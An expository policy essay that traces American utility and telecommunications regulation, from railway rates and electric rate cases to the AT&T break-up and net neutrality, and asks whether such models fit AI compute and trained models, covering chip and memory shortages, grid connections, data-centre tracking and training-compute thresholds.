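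Waite thought the nine elevator firms' "virtual" monopoly was enough to justify regulation, even though no law stopped a tenth firm from building an elevator. The ruling therefore supports regulating a small group of firms, at least when they fix prices together. It gave later judges little help in deciding which other businesses qualified for such regulation. In 1932 the Supreme Court decided that selling ice did not, and struck down an Oklahoma law that required a certificate to open an ice plant. Two years later, the Court stopped trying to define a closed category of businesses that qualified.

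### Railways and the Interstate Commerce Commission

States also capped railway rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate journeys that crossed state lines. Congress had not regulated those journeys either, so they were left unregulated, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. Congress began regulating them the next year, which made railways the first industry under federal regulation, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*.

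Railways gave secret rebates to big shippers such as Standard Oil. On lines with no competitor, they also charged farmers more for a short journey than city merchants paid for a longer one over the same track. The U.S. Congress banned both practices in the *Interstate Commerce Act*, though the new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) could grant exceptions to the rule on short journeys. Each railway also had to print its prices in large type, keep copies at every station, give ten days' notice of an increase, and charge exactly the published price, so any shipper could check his bill.

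The Act did not make a railway share its tracks or terminals with a competing railway. In 1886 the Supreme Court had also ruled that railways did not have to give special accommodation on their trains to express companies, which carried parcels. A railway had to serve people with goods to send, but it did not have to help another business sell a service over its network. Regulators later decided that telephone companies did have to do this.

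The ICC was weak at first. It could order a railway to obey the Act or compensate a customer, but if the railway refused, the ICC had to ask a court to enforce the order. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the ICC could not set future rates. A string of such defeats left it with little real power, according to Gordon's *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set maximum rates after a hearing and prescribe a uniform system of accounts. It also made the ICC's orders binding without court action, so a railway that objected had to sue. Another provision, described in the encyclopaedia entry *Hepburn Act*, barred railways from carrying many goods in which they had a financial interest, except for their own use. Several railways owned coal mines in Pennsylvania and could set freight rates that ruined competing mines. The ban was an early form of structural separation,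 but railways soon had a way around it, because the Supreme Court held in 1909 that a railway could still carry the coal of a mining company whose shares it owned.

### How a state commission controlled an electric company

City councils were the first to regulate electricity, because companies needed the streets for their wires. Some councils threatened to let in a competitor unless the company paid a bribe. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, explain how cities then became too small to regulate electricity, because alternating current could travel much further. By 1917 one plant of efficient size could supply about a third of the people in an average state. Massachusetts adopted state regulation in 1887, and 22 states did so between 1911 and 1915 alone.

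The industry encouraged this. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electric company, wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted". According to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), he feared that cities would otherwise take over the companies. Executives also expected that a protected territory would make borrowing cheaper. *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* (Hausman and Neufeld, 2002) found from bond data for 1910 to 1919 that it did, but only slightly.

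In many states, an electric company that wants to build a power station first needs a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which the state's utility commission grants only if the company shows that customers need the plant. This requirement also protects the company, because a competitor would need a certificate too. According to the Cato Institute, Wisconsin's 1907 law, which other states copied, gave its commission this power along with control over rates, new capacity and companies' issues of shares and bonds.

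While it builds, the company records its spending under headings that the commission prescribes, and the commission's staff can inspect the books. To charge customers for the plant, the company files a new tariff (its published list of prices and terms), and the commission opens a rate case, where consumer advocates and large customers can question the company's witnesses under oath. Once the commission approves the tariff, the company may not privately agree on a different price with a favoured customer.

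The commission also checks whether the spending was justified. In a prudence review, it asks whether a competent manager would have made the same decision with the information available at the time. If the plant is not also "used and useful", the commission leaves it out of the rate base (Wyoming Legislature, 2023).

A utility can spend prudently on a plant it never finishes. In 1980 a group of utilities including Pittsburgh's Duquesne Light cancelled four planned nuclear plants, on which Duquesne had already spent about $35 million. Pennsylvania's commission found the spending prudent, but a state law barred utilities from charging customers for plants that never ran. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1989. Such decisions protect customers but alarm investors. Lyon and John Mayo found in 2005 that when regulators refused to let a utility recover the full cost of a nuclear plant, other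 owners of nuclear plants in the same state invested less.

### The rate formula

American regulators calculate what a utility may collect from its customers with one formula, which appears in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*:

revenue = operating cost + depreciation + tax + (allowed return × rate base)

Suppose a power company spends $400 million a year on fuel, wages and maintenance, and pays $50 million in tax. Its plant loses $100 million in value each year through wear and age. Its rate base is $1 billion, and the commission allows a return of 10 per cent, or $100 million. The company may therefore collect $650 million a year. If it sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, the average price is 6.5 cents per kWh.

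The company must pay interest on its debts out of the $100 million return, so only part of it is profit. The return is also not guaranteed, because the price usually stays fixed until the next rate case, which may be years away. In the meantime, the company keeps any savings from cutting its costs, but it earns less than 10 per cent if its sales fall.

Each year's depreciation also comes off the rate base. If the company builds nothing, its rate base falls to $900 million the next year and its return to $90 million. It has to invest $100 million a year to keep its earnings level. The company earns no return on fuel and wages, however much it spends on them, because customers repay those expenses at cost. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* calls the result a "spend more, make more" system.

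Now suppose the company buys $200 million of equipment that nobody needs. Investors charge it 8 per cent for the money, or $16 million a year, and the commission lets it earn 10 per cent, or $20 million, so shareholders gain $4 million a year. Customers pay the $20 million plus, if the equipment lasts 25 years, $8 million a year for depreciation. The price rises from 6.5 cents to almost 6.8. A prudence review should catch this, but the company knows its network far better than the commission does. The incentive reverses if the allowed return is too low. At 7 per cent, the company would lose $2 million a year on the same purchase, and it would have reason to put off useful investments too.

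Averch and Johnson (1962) first set out this incentive in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*. They added that a regulated firm may expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, because the capital it uses there can also earn a return. It may then drive out competitors with lower costs. They applied their model to the telephone and telegraph industry.

For decades economists considered the evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect weak. The best recent test is *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), which covers forty years of rate cases at all the major American electricity and gas utilities. It estimates that regulators allowed shareholders a return one to five percentage points higher than investors would have required, and that each extra point led a utility to own 3 to 4 per cent more capital. Customers overpaid by about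 $7 billion a year, though the estimates range from $3 billion to $11 billion.

Most of that money was excess return on capital the utilities would have owned anyway. Much less of it went to needless equipment, so the main problem was that regulators set returns too high. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities ask for a new rate case quickly when the cost of capital rises and wait when it falls. They also found that commissions tend to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions.

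### Did regulation lower prices?

In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in states with and without regulatory commissions, using data from the early 1920s, when about a third of the states still had no commission. After allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydroelectric power, they found a price difference of less than 5 per cent, which was statistically weak. Until the 1960s most economists had assumed that commissions kept prices well below what a monopoly would charge. The finding persuaded many economists that regulation achieved little.

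Sam Peltzman explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that the figure was wrong because Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the variable that marked a state as regulated and had used the wrong kind of logarithm. With both errors corrected, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. The corrected result is still not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or with none.

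City councils still regulated electric companies in states without a commission, so Stigler and Friedland were also comparing two kinds of regulation, a problem that no correction can fix. Gregg Jarrell made this point in 1978. He found that the states that adopted commissions early had started with lower prices, which then fell more slowly than prices elsewhere. He thought this suggested regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

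Lyon and Wilson found, in census data from 1902 to 1937, that utilities' investment fell substantially after a state took over regulation. This supports Jarrell's view that state commissions let monopolies raise their prices, since utilities would then have sold less power and needed fewer plants. Utilities might instead have cut prices more slowly to fund investment that corrupt councils had deterred, but in that case they should have built more once commissions gave investors better protection.

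In 1971 Stigler gave the usual explanation for capture, which is that a regulated company has far more at stake than any one customer. The needless equipment in the example above costs a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year about $28 a year, which is hardly enough to justify spending a day at a hearing. It is worth $4 million a year to the company's shareholders, which is enough to pay for many lawyers. Later economists, including Peltzman, broadened the theory to allow for regulation that benefits other groups, and Stigler came to agree.

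Influence can also be cheap. Van Orden's *Power Play* found that after Congress repealed a law limiting utilities' political donations, utilities gave only $45,000 a year more, and commissions authorised about $4 million a year in additional returns.

### Trucks and airlines

Capture was clearest in industries that were never natural monopolies, such as trucking. Anyone with a truck could haul freight until 1935, when Congress put interstate trucking under the ICC. Railways, which were losing business to trucks, supported the law. A new trucking firm then needed a certificate, and existing firms could object to its application. Certificates specified the goods and often the route, so some trucks had to return empty. From 1948 truckers could also agree on prices without breaking antitrust law.

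The ICC's trucking rules exempted farm products, including fresh poultry but not cooked poultry. The economist Thomas Gale Moore reported that truckers charged nearly 50 per cent more to carry cooked poultry than fresh. Congress opened the industry to newcomers in 1980, and the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years. Drivers had also benefited from the high prices. The economist Nancy Rose found that unionised drivers earned about 50 per cent more than others before 1980 and less than 30 per cent more afterwards.

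Airlines had a similar regime under the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled their routes and fares from 1938. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a scheduled airline and approved none. It had no power over flights within a single state. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as a flight of similar length from Boston to Washington, whose fare the board controlled.

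Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978. Fares had already been falling for years as planes improved, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of deregulation. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston instead estimated that fares in 1993 were 22 per cent lower than they would have been if regulation had continued. Not everybody gained. The federal government has had to subsidise flights to small towns, and mergers have left four airlines with roughly three-quarters of domestic traffic.

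Electricity customers did less well. From the late 1990s, about half the states opened power generation or sales to competition, while local wires remained regulated monopolies. The economist Steve Cicala examined fuel purchases and found that deregulated power plants saved about $1 billion a year, according to Knowledge Problem's *When Does State Utility Regulation Distort Costs?*. Yet Phenomenal World reports that households in deregulated states pay 6 per cent more than those in regulated ones. Some of that gap existed before deregulation, because states with high prices were the most eager to try it. Competition also failed in California, where Enron and other traders drove up prices in 2000 and 2001 and the state had rolling blackouts.

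### Access and investment

Defenders of utility regulation emphasise what the companies built more than the prices they charged. A utility that can count on recovering its costs can build ahead of demand. Phenomenal World credits this assurance for the power plants and transmission lines built in the 1950s and 1960s, when electricity prices were falling. Telephones spread under similar regulation, from about 37 per cent of American households in 1940 to about 90 per cent in 1970. Regulators helped by keeping long-distance prices high so that local service could be cheap, but rising incomes and better equipment also contributed.

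Rural America is a harder case for the defenders. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had electricity from a power line, although most states had had commissions for 20 years. Companies did not consider miles of wire to a few farms a reasonable extension of their lines, so the duty to serve did little for those farms. Most farms got power after 1935, when the federal government began making low-interest loans for rural lines, mainly to farmer-owned cooperatives.

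### Telephones and computers

According to Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, AT&T controlled more than 85 per cent of local service, 85 per cent of long-distance service and 82 per cent of the telephone equipment market before its break-up. AT&T did not let customers attach other companies' equipment to its lines, which it said could damage the network, whereas electricity customers could plug in any company's lamp. It even tried to ban the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that clipped over the mouthpiece for privacy, until a court stopped it in 1956.

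In 1968 the FCC ruled that telephone customers could attach the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to telephone lines, and any other device that did not harm the network. It later adopted a standard plug and socket. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and fax machines, answering machines and modems followed. The boundary between the network and what people did with it was unusually clear because it was a physical socket on the wall.

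Computing had no clear boundary between the services regulators covered and those they didn't. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three Computer Inquiries to decide which computer services delivered over telephone lines it should regulate. In 1971 it left data processing unregulated, but required large telephone companies to sell it only through separate subsidiaries. For services that mixed processing with communication, it would decide case by case which was the main purpose. That soon became unworkable because telephone exchanges were turning into computers.

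The second inquiry, which ended in 1980, produced a better test. A basic service carries a customer's information without changing it. An enhanced service uses a computer to change the information, add to it, or let the customer interact with stored information. By that test, a chatbot's answer is an enhanced service and the line that carries it is a basic one. The FCC regulated basic service as common carriage and left enhanced services unregulated. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary, which had to buy its lines on the same published terms as everyone else.

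These rules helped the early internet. In the 1990s thousands of small companies offered internet access over telephone lines without needing the telephone company's permission, because a customer's modem just made a local call. But the separation also delayed voicemail. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T build voicemail into its network because storing messages was an enhanced service, and local telephone companies could not sell it until 1988. The economist Jerry Hausman later estimated that by 1994 voicemail was worth more than $1 billion a year to consumers.

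In the third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC decided to let telephone companies combine the two businesses if they kept separate accounts and gave competitors comparable connections. An appeals court twice sent the plan back because the FCC had not shown that these safeguards would work. Any regulator that lets a company own both a network and a service that uses it has to watch for thousands of small acts of favouritism, but if the regulator bans owning both, customers may wait years for a product that works best inside the network.

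### Breaking up AT&T

The US Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, arguing that it used its control of local lines to hold back competing long-distance companies and equipment makers. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies at the start of 1984. It kept its long-distance business, its equipment maker, Western Electric, and most of its research centre, Bell Laboratories. The regional companies had to connect all long-distance companies on equal terms and could not sell most long-distance service themselves, so they had little to gain by favouring one over another.

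The share of equipment that the local companies bought from Western Electric fell quickly, from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. Lawrence cites research showing that telecommunications patents became more numerous and more varied after the break-up. Bell Laboratories, whose researchers had won several Nobel Prizes, produced as many high-quality patents as before, although many people had feared that the break-up would harm it. Lawrence was policy director of the Justice Department division that had brought the case, but the purchasing figures do not depend on anyone's judgement.

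Under a structural separation, someone still has to decide which businesses fall on each side. For 12 years, a federal judge, Harold Greene, ruled on the regional telephone companies' requests to enter new businesses. During that time, mobile phones and the internet made the distinction between local and long-distance calls less and less meaningful.

### Sharing the network

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced that separation with sharing rules. A regional company could sell long-distance service to its local customers once it had met 14 conditions for opening its local network. It had to connect competitors' calls, sell competitors its own services at a wholesale discount, and rent them parts of the network, such as the copper wire into a customer's home. Congress had excused the railways from this kind of sharing in 1887.

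The hardest question was how much rent the regional companies could charge. The FCC based it on what each part would cost in an efficient network built with current technology, which could be much less than the company had actually spent. The regional companies said they would have no reason to build lines that competitors could rent so cheaply, while the newcomers said they could not start without them. The Supreme Court upheld the pricing method in 2002, but an appeals court rejected the FCC's list of what the companies had to share that same year and again in 2004. The FCC then withdrew the arrangement that most newcomers used. Many newcomers had already gone bankrupt, and the competition that lasted came mainly from cable and mobile companies with their own networks.

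Brookings counts more than 100 rulemakings and other FCC actions under the Act, and concludes that "scale won". In 2005 one of the seven regional companies bought AT&T, its former parent, and took its name. Sharing rules have worked better elsewhere. In France a start-up called Free used rented lines to force down the price of broadband, and a 2010 Harvard review for the FCC credited similar rules with improving broadband in several countries. The American experience is therefore better evidence of the effects of eight years of litigation over what had to be shared and at what price than of the effects of sharing itself.

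### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules require an internet provider to carry all lawful content without blocking it, slowing it down or charging for priority. Supporters fear that without these rules, companies such as Verizon and Comcast would discriminate against content from firms they do not own or do not like (Candeub, 2020, *Bargaining for Free Speech*). The rules do not require providers to share their wires. The dispute has been about whether internet providers are common carriers.

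The 1996 Act turned the FCC's two categories into "telecommunications service", which is common carriage, and "information service", which is not. Broadband fits both descriptions because it moves data unchanged, but providers combine it with computing functions such as looking up the numerical address behind a website's name. In 2002 the FCC classed cable broadband as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court let that stand because the statute was ambiguous. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that cable providers offer transmission as well as computing functions, just as a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's homes offers delivery as well as pizza.

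The FCC then tried to require neutrality without common carriage. In 2008 it ordered Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing, but a court overturned the order in 2010. The FCC wrote formal rules that year, and a court struck down most of them in 2014 because they treated providers as common carriers, which the FCC had said they were not. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and rewrote the rules, but chose not to regulate prices or require network sharing. It reversed itself in 2017, under a Republican majority, and again in 2024, under a Democratic one. Courts upheld the 2015 decision and most of the 2017 one, since judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

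In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference. On 2 January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, three appeals judges interpreted the statute themselves and struck down the 2024 rules. They held that broadband is an information service because it lets customers retrieve and store information, even when other companies hold it, whereas a traditional telephone line only carries what the callers say.

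The basic-and-enhanced test worked well when one company supplied the line and another supplied the computer. It became unclear how to apply the test once a single provider sold both together, and for more than 20 years the classification depended largely on who ran the FCC. In *Uncommon Carriage*, Reid (2024) examines telecommunications law since the Civil War and questions whether common carriage is a coherent field. California and several other states still have their own net neutrality laws, but a national rule would now need an Act of Congress, and Congress would be wise to specify which service the rule covers.

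## How do computing power and AI models differ from broadcast spectrum?

American law made broadcasters trustees because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. AI companies also face shortages, and in 2026 they cannot get all the memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections they want. Unlike spectrum, however, computing power comes from factories and power stations, and a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

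| | Broadcast spectrum | Compute | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Fixed, though better equipment fits more into it | Manufactured, and more than doubling every year | Costly to make once, almost free to copy |
| Rivalry in use | Two stations on one frequency ruin both signals | One job occupies a chip and others wait | Any number of people can run copies, if they have compute |
| First owner | Nobody, until Congress took control | Whoever bought the chips | The developer |
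| Range of uses | One for each broadcast licence | Almost any AI work | Almost any work with information |
| Finding the holder | Easy, because the signal leads to the transmitter | Easy for large sites, often hard for their users | Easy behind an API, hopeless for copies of open weights |
| Moving abroad | Impossible | Hard for an existing site, easier for the next one | A matter of hours |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Months |

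### Supply and rivalry

Hoover opened 96 channels for AM radio in the 1920s, and a century later the band has 117. Computing power grows much faster. According to *Data Insights*, a series by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. If the present rate lasted for the eight years of a broadcast licence, quarterly sales at the end would be about 1,500 times those at the start. The rate probably won't last that long, but the capacity a regulator allocated today would still be a small part of the total by the first renewal.

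In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold over a year, while computing capacity as a whole had grown 2.6-fold.

Even as computing capacity grows, one company's use of it leaves less for others. A chip that spends an hour on one company's model can't spend the same hour on another's, and nobody can save an idle hour for later. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) describes computing capacity, data and algorithms as "non-rivalrous", meaning that people can share them without using them up, but that is true only of data and algorithms.

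The mistake matters because the essay then argues that large technology companies create scarcity by closing off what they could share. If a regulator orders a company to open its cluster (a large group of chips working together), somebody else loses capacity, and the regulator has to decide whose work gets priority. But if it orders a developer to publish a model's weights, the developer can still use the model as much as before, although it loses the exclusivity it was selling.

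Rivalry is more severe for spectrum than for chips, because stations that share a frequency interfere with each other, while customers who want the same chips can bid for them or take turns. So even someone who rejects Coase's case for a market in frequencies has less reason to doubt that a market can allocate chips.

### Scarcity and queues

The supply of radio frequencies is fixed, however high the price. High prices for memory chips lead companies to make more of them, though buyers have to wait for new factories to be built. A permanent licensing system makes more sense for a permanent shortage than for a temporary one.

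Shortages of AI chips can ease quickly. In 2025, memory and packaging limited supply more than the processors themselves did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced processor output. Packaging was the first big bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. TSMC's advanced packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

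Memory is the worse problem in 2026, and forecasters disagree about how long it will last. Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and cannot see when it will catch up with demand (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). A consultancy forecasts that the gap will narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*), and investors already worry about oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

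Micron benefits when customers expect the shortage to last, because they sign long contracts, so its forecast deserves some discount. But Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites estimates that makers would have to raise output by about 12 per cent a year to close the gap and will manage about 7.5 per cent. Some of the delay is also deliberate, since IDC (2026), a market research firm, finds that the large producers are putting profit ahead of volume. They have reason to be careful, as Micron lost nearly $6 billion in 2023, after the previous boom. The industry swings between shortage and glut, so buyers face a temporary wait for supply, even if it lasts until 2030.

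Electricity supply is slower to expand, but the delays are still waits for manufactured equipment. Buyers worldwide have ordered 110 gigawatts of gas turbines, while makers can produce 60 to 70, according to National Law Review's *How the Data Center Boom Is Squeezing Oilfield Services Companies*. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports waits of about five years for a turbine and two to three for a transformer. It adds that manufacturers are expanding existing factories modestly and building few new ones.

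Grid connections come closest to lasting scarcity. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to connect new data centres and power plants to the grid. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Where a new transmission line is needed, it takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the IEA. Money alone is not enough to build one, because a line also needs land, permits and local consent. In November 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

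Even this scarcity is local and partly a product of rules. Gillett blames grid operators for handling requests first come, first served, which can leave a valuable project waiting for years behind one that may never go ahead. The bottlenecks do slow the whole industry. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) kept its forecast of data centres' electricity demand in 2030 close to the previous year's, despite much higher spending, because energy and technology supplies are limited. But demand is still growing. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple.

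A temporary shortage can still have lasting effects on who competes. Micron has already committed more than 75 per cent of its 2027 output, much of it under multi-year contracts. A start-up that arrives in 2027 with enough money may find little left to buy, and its rivals may already have won the customers by the time the shortage ends. *Red Lion* made a similar point about early licensees, but the government chose those licensees, whereas Micron chose its own customers. The risk supports access rules that apply during a shortage, with an expiry date or a test for when it has ended. It gives less support to a broadcast-style licence, whose justification assumes a permanent shortage.

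### Owners, users and borders

In 1926 Congress could make broadcasters waive any claim to own a frequency because they needed a licence to stay on the air. AI companies already own their chips or rent them from someone who does, so a government that wants them to accept trustee duties in exchange for a privilege has to find something else to offer.

Public money can give the government a basis for imposing conditions on AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee to help finance AI infrastructure, then softened the proposal after criticism. Brookings compares this with the land grants and loans that Congress gave the western railways from 1862. The government secured low rates for its own freight and passengers, but farmers in towns with one railway had no such protection until the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The lesson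 that a government should attach its conditions before it pays is sound, but those conditions would bind only the companies that take the money.

Large sites are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. That is more than the average electricity demand of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 is second, at about 946 megawatts. The estimates can easily be off by more than the difference between the two, so their order is uncertain.

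Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers find AI data centres from public evidence. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites need large outdoor cooling units, which satellites can photograph. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and estimated a cooling capacity that almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. The method can fail. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another and got an impossibly high figure. In December 2026 they estimated that their database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. A government could cover more of it by requiring owners to register.

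The owner of a computing site may not be its user, and the contracts between them are often secret. A table by Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Amazon's sites, some capacity at a site of the cloud company Fluidstack, and Colossus 1, which belongs to a rival developer, SpaceXAI. A broadcast licence covered the company that both ran the transmitter and chose the programmes. A compute licence for the owner of Colossus 1 would put duties on SpaceXAI for models that Anthropic trains or runs there. The law would have to license the tenant as well, or make the owner responsible for what the tenant does.

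A company can also build its next data center in another country. The same table shows a site in the United Arab Emirates, owned by the local firm G42 for OpenAI's use, that by 2028 would have more than twice the computing power of the largest site in May 2026. A company can train a model in Abu Dhabi and sell it in Chicago, whereas a radio station that wants listeners in Chicago has to send its signal there. The United States uses export rules to try to control where chips go, with mixed success. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Model weights are even harder to keep in the country because they can be sent abroad over the internet.

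### One input, many uses

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) is economists' standard account of general-purpose technologies, which spread across many industries, keep improving, and make invention in those industries more productive. The steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor are examples. Better electric motors replaced steam engines and also made it worthwhile to redesign factories, since each machine could have its own motor.

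The third property can be stated mathematically. Let *z* be the quality of the general-purpose technology, *T* the level of an industry's own technology, and *R*(*z*, *T*) the industry's return. The two are complements if ∂²*R*/∂*z*∂*T* > 0, which means that improving one raises the payoff from improving the other. This creates an incentive problem, because neither side collects the whole benefit of its own inventions. Suppose a better chip would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $60 million to each of three industries. If the chip maker can collect only half of that value through its prices, it gets $90 million and drops the project, even though the chip would have been worth $180 million to the three industries combined. An industry that improves its own products also raises demand for better chips, which helps other industries that paid nothing. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg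 concluded that innovation tends to come too late and that there tends to be too little of it.

AI fits the description reasonably well. Much of the world's AI compute serves organisations other than the leading model developers, and Epoch AI lists image generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems among the likely uses of that compute. AI is also changing how people do research. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August.

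Under the theory, a regulator has reason to keep access wide and prices near cost, because each new user may invent something. But if the regulator pushes prices too low, the supplier has less reason to improve the technology, and every industry that depends on it suffers.

A "public interest" test would be harder to apply to compute than to broadcasting. The FCC struggled even to decide which of two companies would run the better television station. If a commission had one gigawatt of computing capacity to award, and the applicants were a drug company, a seller of coding agents, a film studio and the Defense Department, it would have to weigh earlier treatments against cheaper software, films and military strength. Those are questions for elections and budgets, and an expert agency would have no common measure for settling them. The winner could also use the capacity for something else afterwards,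 since the same chips can screen drug molecules and generate film scenes.

The commission could avoid some of this by dividing capacity among purposes before choosing applicants, much as the FCC sets aside bands for television, aircraft and mobile phones. A reserved share for university research might work. But violations would be harder to detect than a transmitter on the wrong frequency, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever kind of computation it is doing.

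Electricity, like computing power, is a general-purpose technology, and state commissions have regulated it for more than a century without asking whether a customer's use of it is worthwhile. The wide range of uses is therefore a serious objection to a trustee model for compute, but a much weaker one to a utility model. The electricity precedent is less reassuring for AI models, because a model can teach a burglar how to break in and electricity cannot.

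### Why control over large clusters weakens

Over time, a developer needs less money to reach any given level of AI performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the falling cost to better chips, which provide more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which get more performance from the same number of operations. As a result, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

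The biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first, and everyone else follows. Controlling the largest computing clusters therefore limits access to a dangerous capability when it is new, but less so over time. Regulators have set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

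Suppose a capability first appears at 10²⁶ training operations and the compute needed then falls by two-thirds a year. After two years the requirement is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and after three about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. A regulator can lower its threshold, but it then has to supervise more and more developers, including many whose models are harmless. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) favour such thresholds as a first filter but acknowledge this problem. They note that there are also reasons to raise a threshold, and that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

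Recent figures suggest that the hold weakens quickly. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. This excludes the cost of training, but it determines how many people can afford a capability once a model has it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

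Efficiency explains only part of that short lag. Z.ai trained its model outside the reach of any American licensing scheme and then chose to publish the weights. Stricter rules on publication could lengthen the lag where they applied, but nobody can recall weights already in circulation. A compute shortage would not necessarily lengthen the lag. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that the most capable agents will become more expensive, but that smaller, cheaper models will quickly catch up with today's best.

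Radio also became more efficient. Digital television fits several programmes into a channel that once carried one, and mobile networks reuse the same frequencies in different cells. These gains made spectrum more useful, but everyone who used those frequencies still needed permission to transmit. More efficient AI, by contrast, lets developers do without the very large clusters that a licensing scheme would cover. Control over clusters can still provide time, which Pilz and colleagues suggest using to test the newest models for dangerous abilities and to prepare defences before others can reproduce those abilities.

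### The case for the analogy

The government created much of the spectrum shortage itself, which weakens the contrast between natural and manufactured scarcity. In 1952 the FCC spread television channels among more than a thousand communities under a national plan, so that as many as possible could have a local station. Most cities got three or fewer channels on the VHF band, the only one that most sets could receive, and the country had three national networks for decades. AT&T asked for mobile telephone frequencies in 1947, but the FCC did not license commercial cellular service until the 1980s. If courts accepted trustee duties for a scarcity that was partly the result of policy, the argument runs, they should not reject them for compute on the ground that export rules and grid connection queues cause some of its scarcity.

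This is a fair answer to anyone who says that spectrum is naturally scarce and compute is not, but it is a weaker argument for the public-trustee model. When a rule causes a shortage, the government can change the rule. For both television channels and grid connections, doing so might have helped the public more than supervising the few who got them.

A better, practical argument is that licensing suits activities that few people can carry out and that officials can see. Frontier training meets both conditions. Heim and Koessler note that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 20,000 of them for six months. The number of operations is a more convenient measure than any the FCC had of a broadcaster's service to the public, because a developer can estimate the total before training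 starts and a cloud company can check it without learning the model's secrets.

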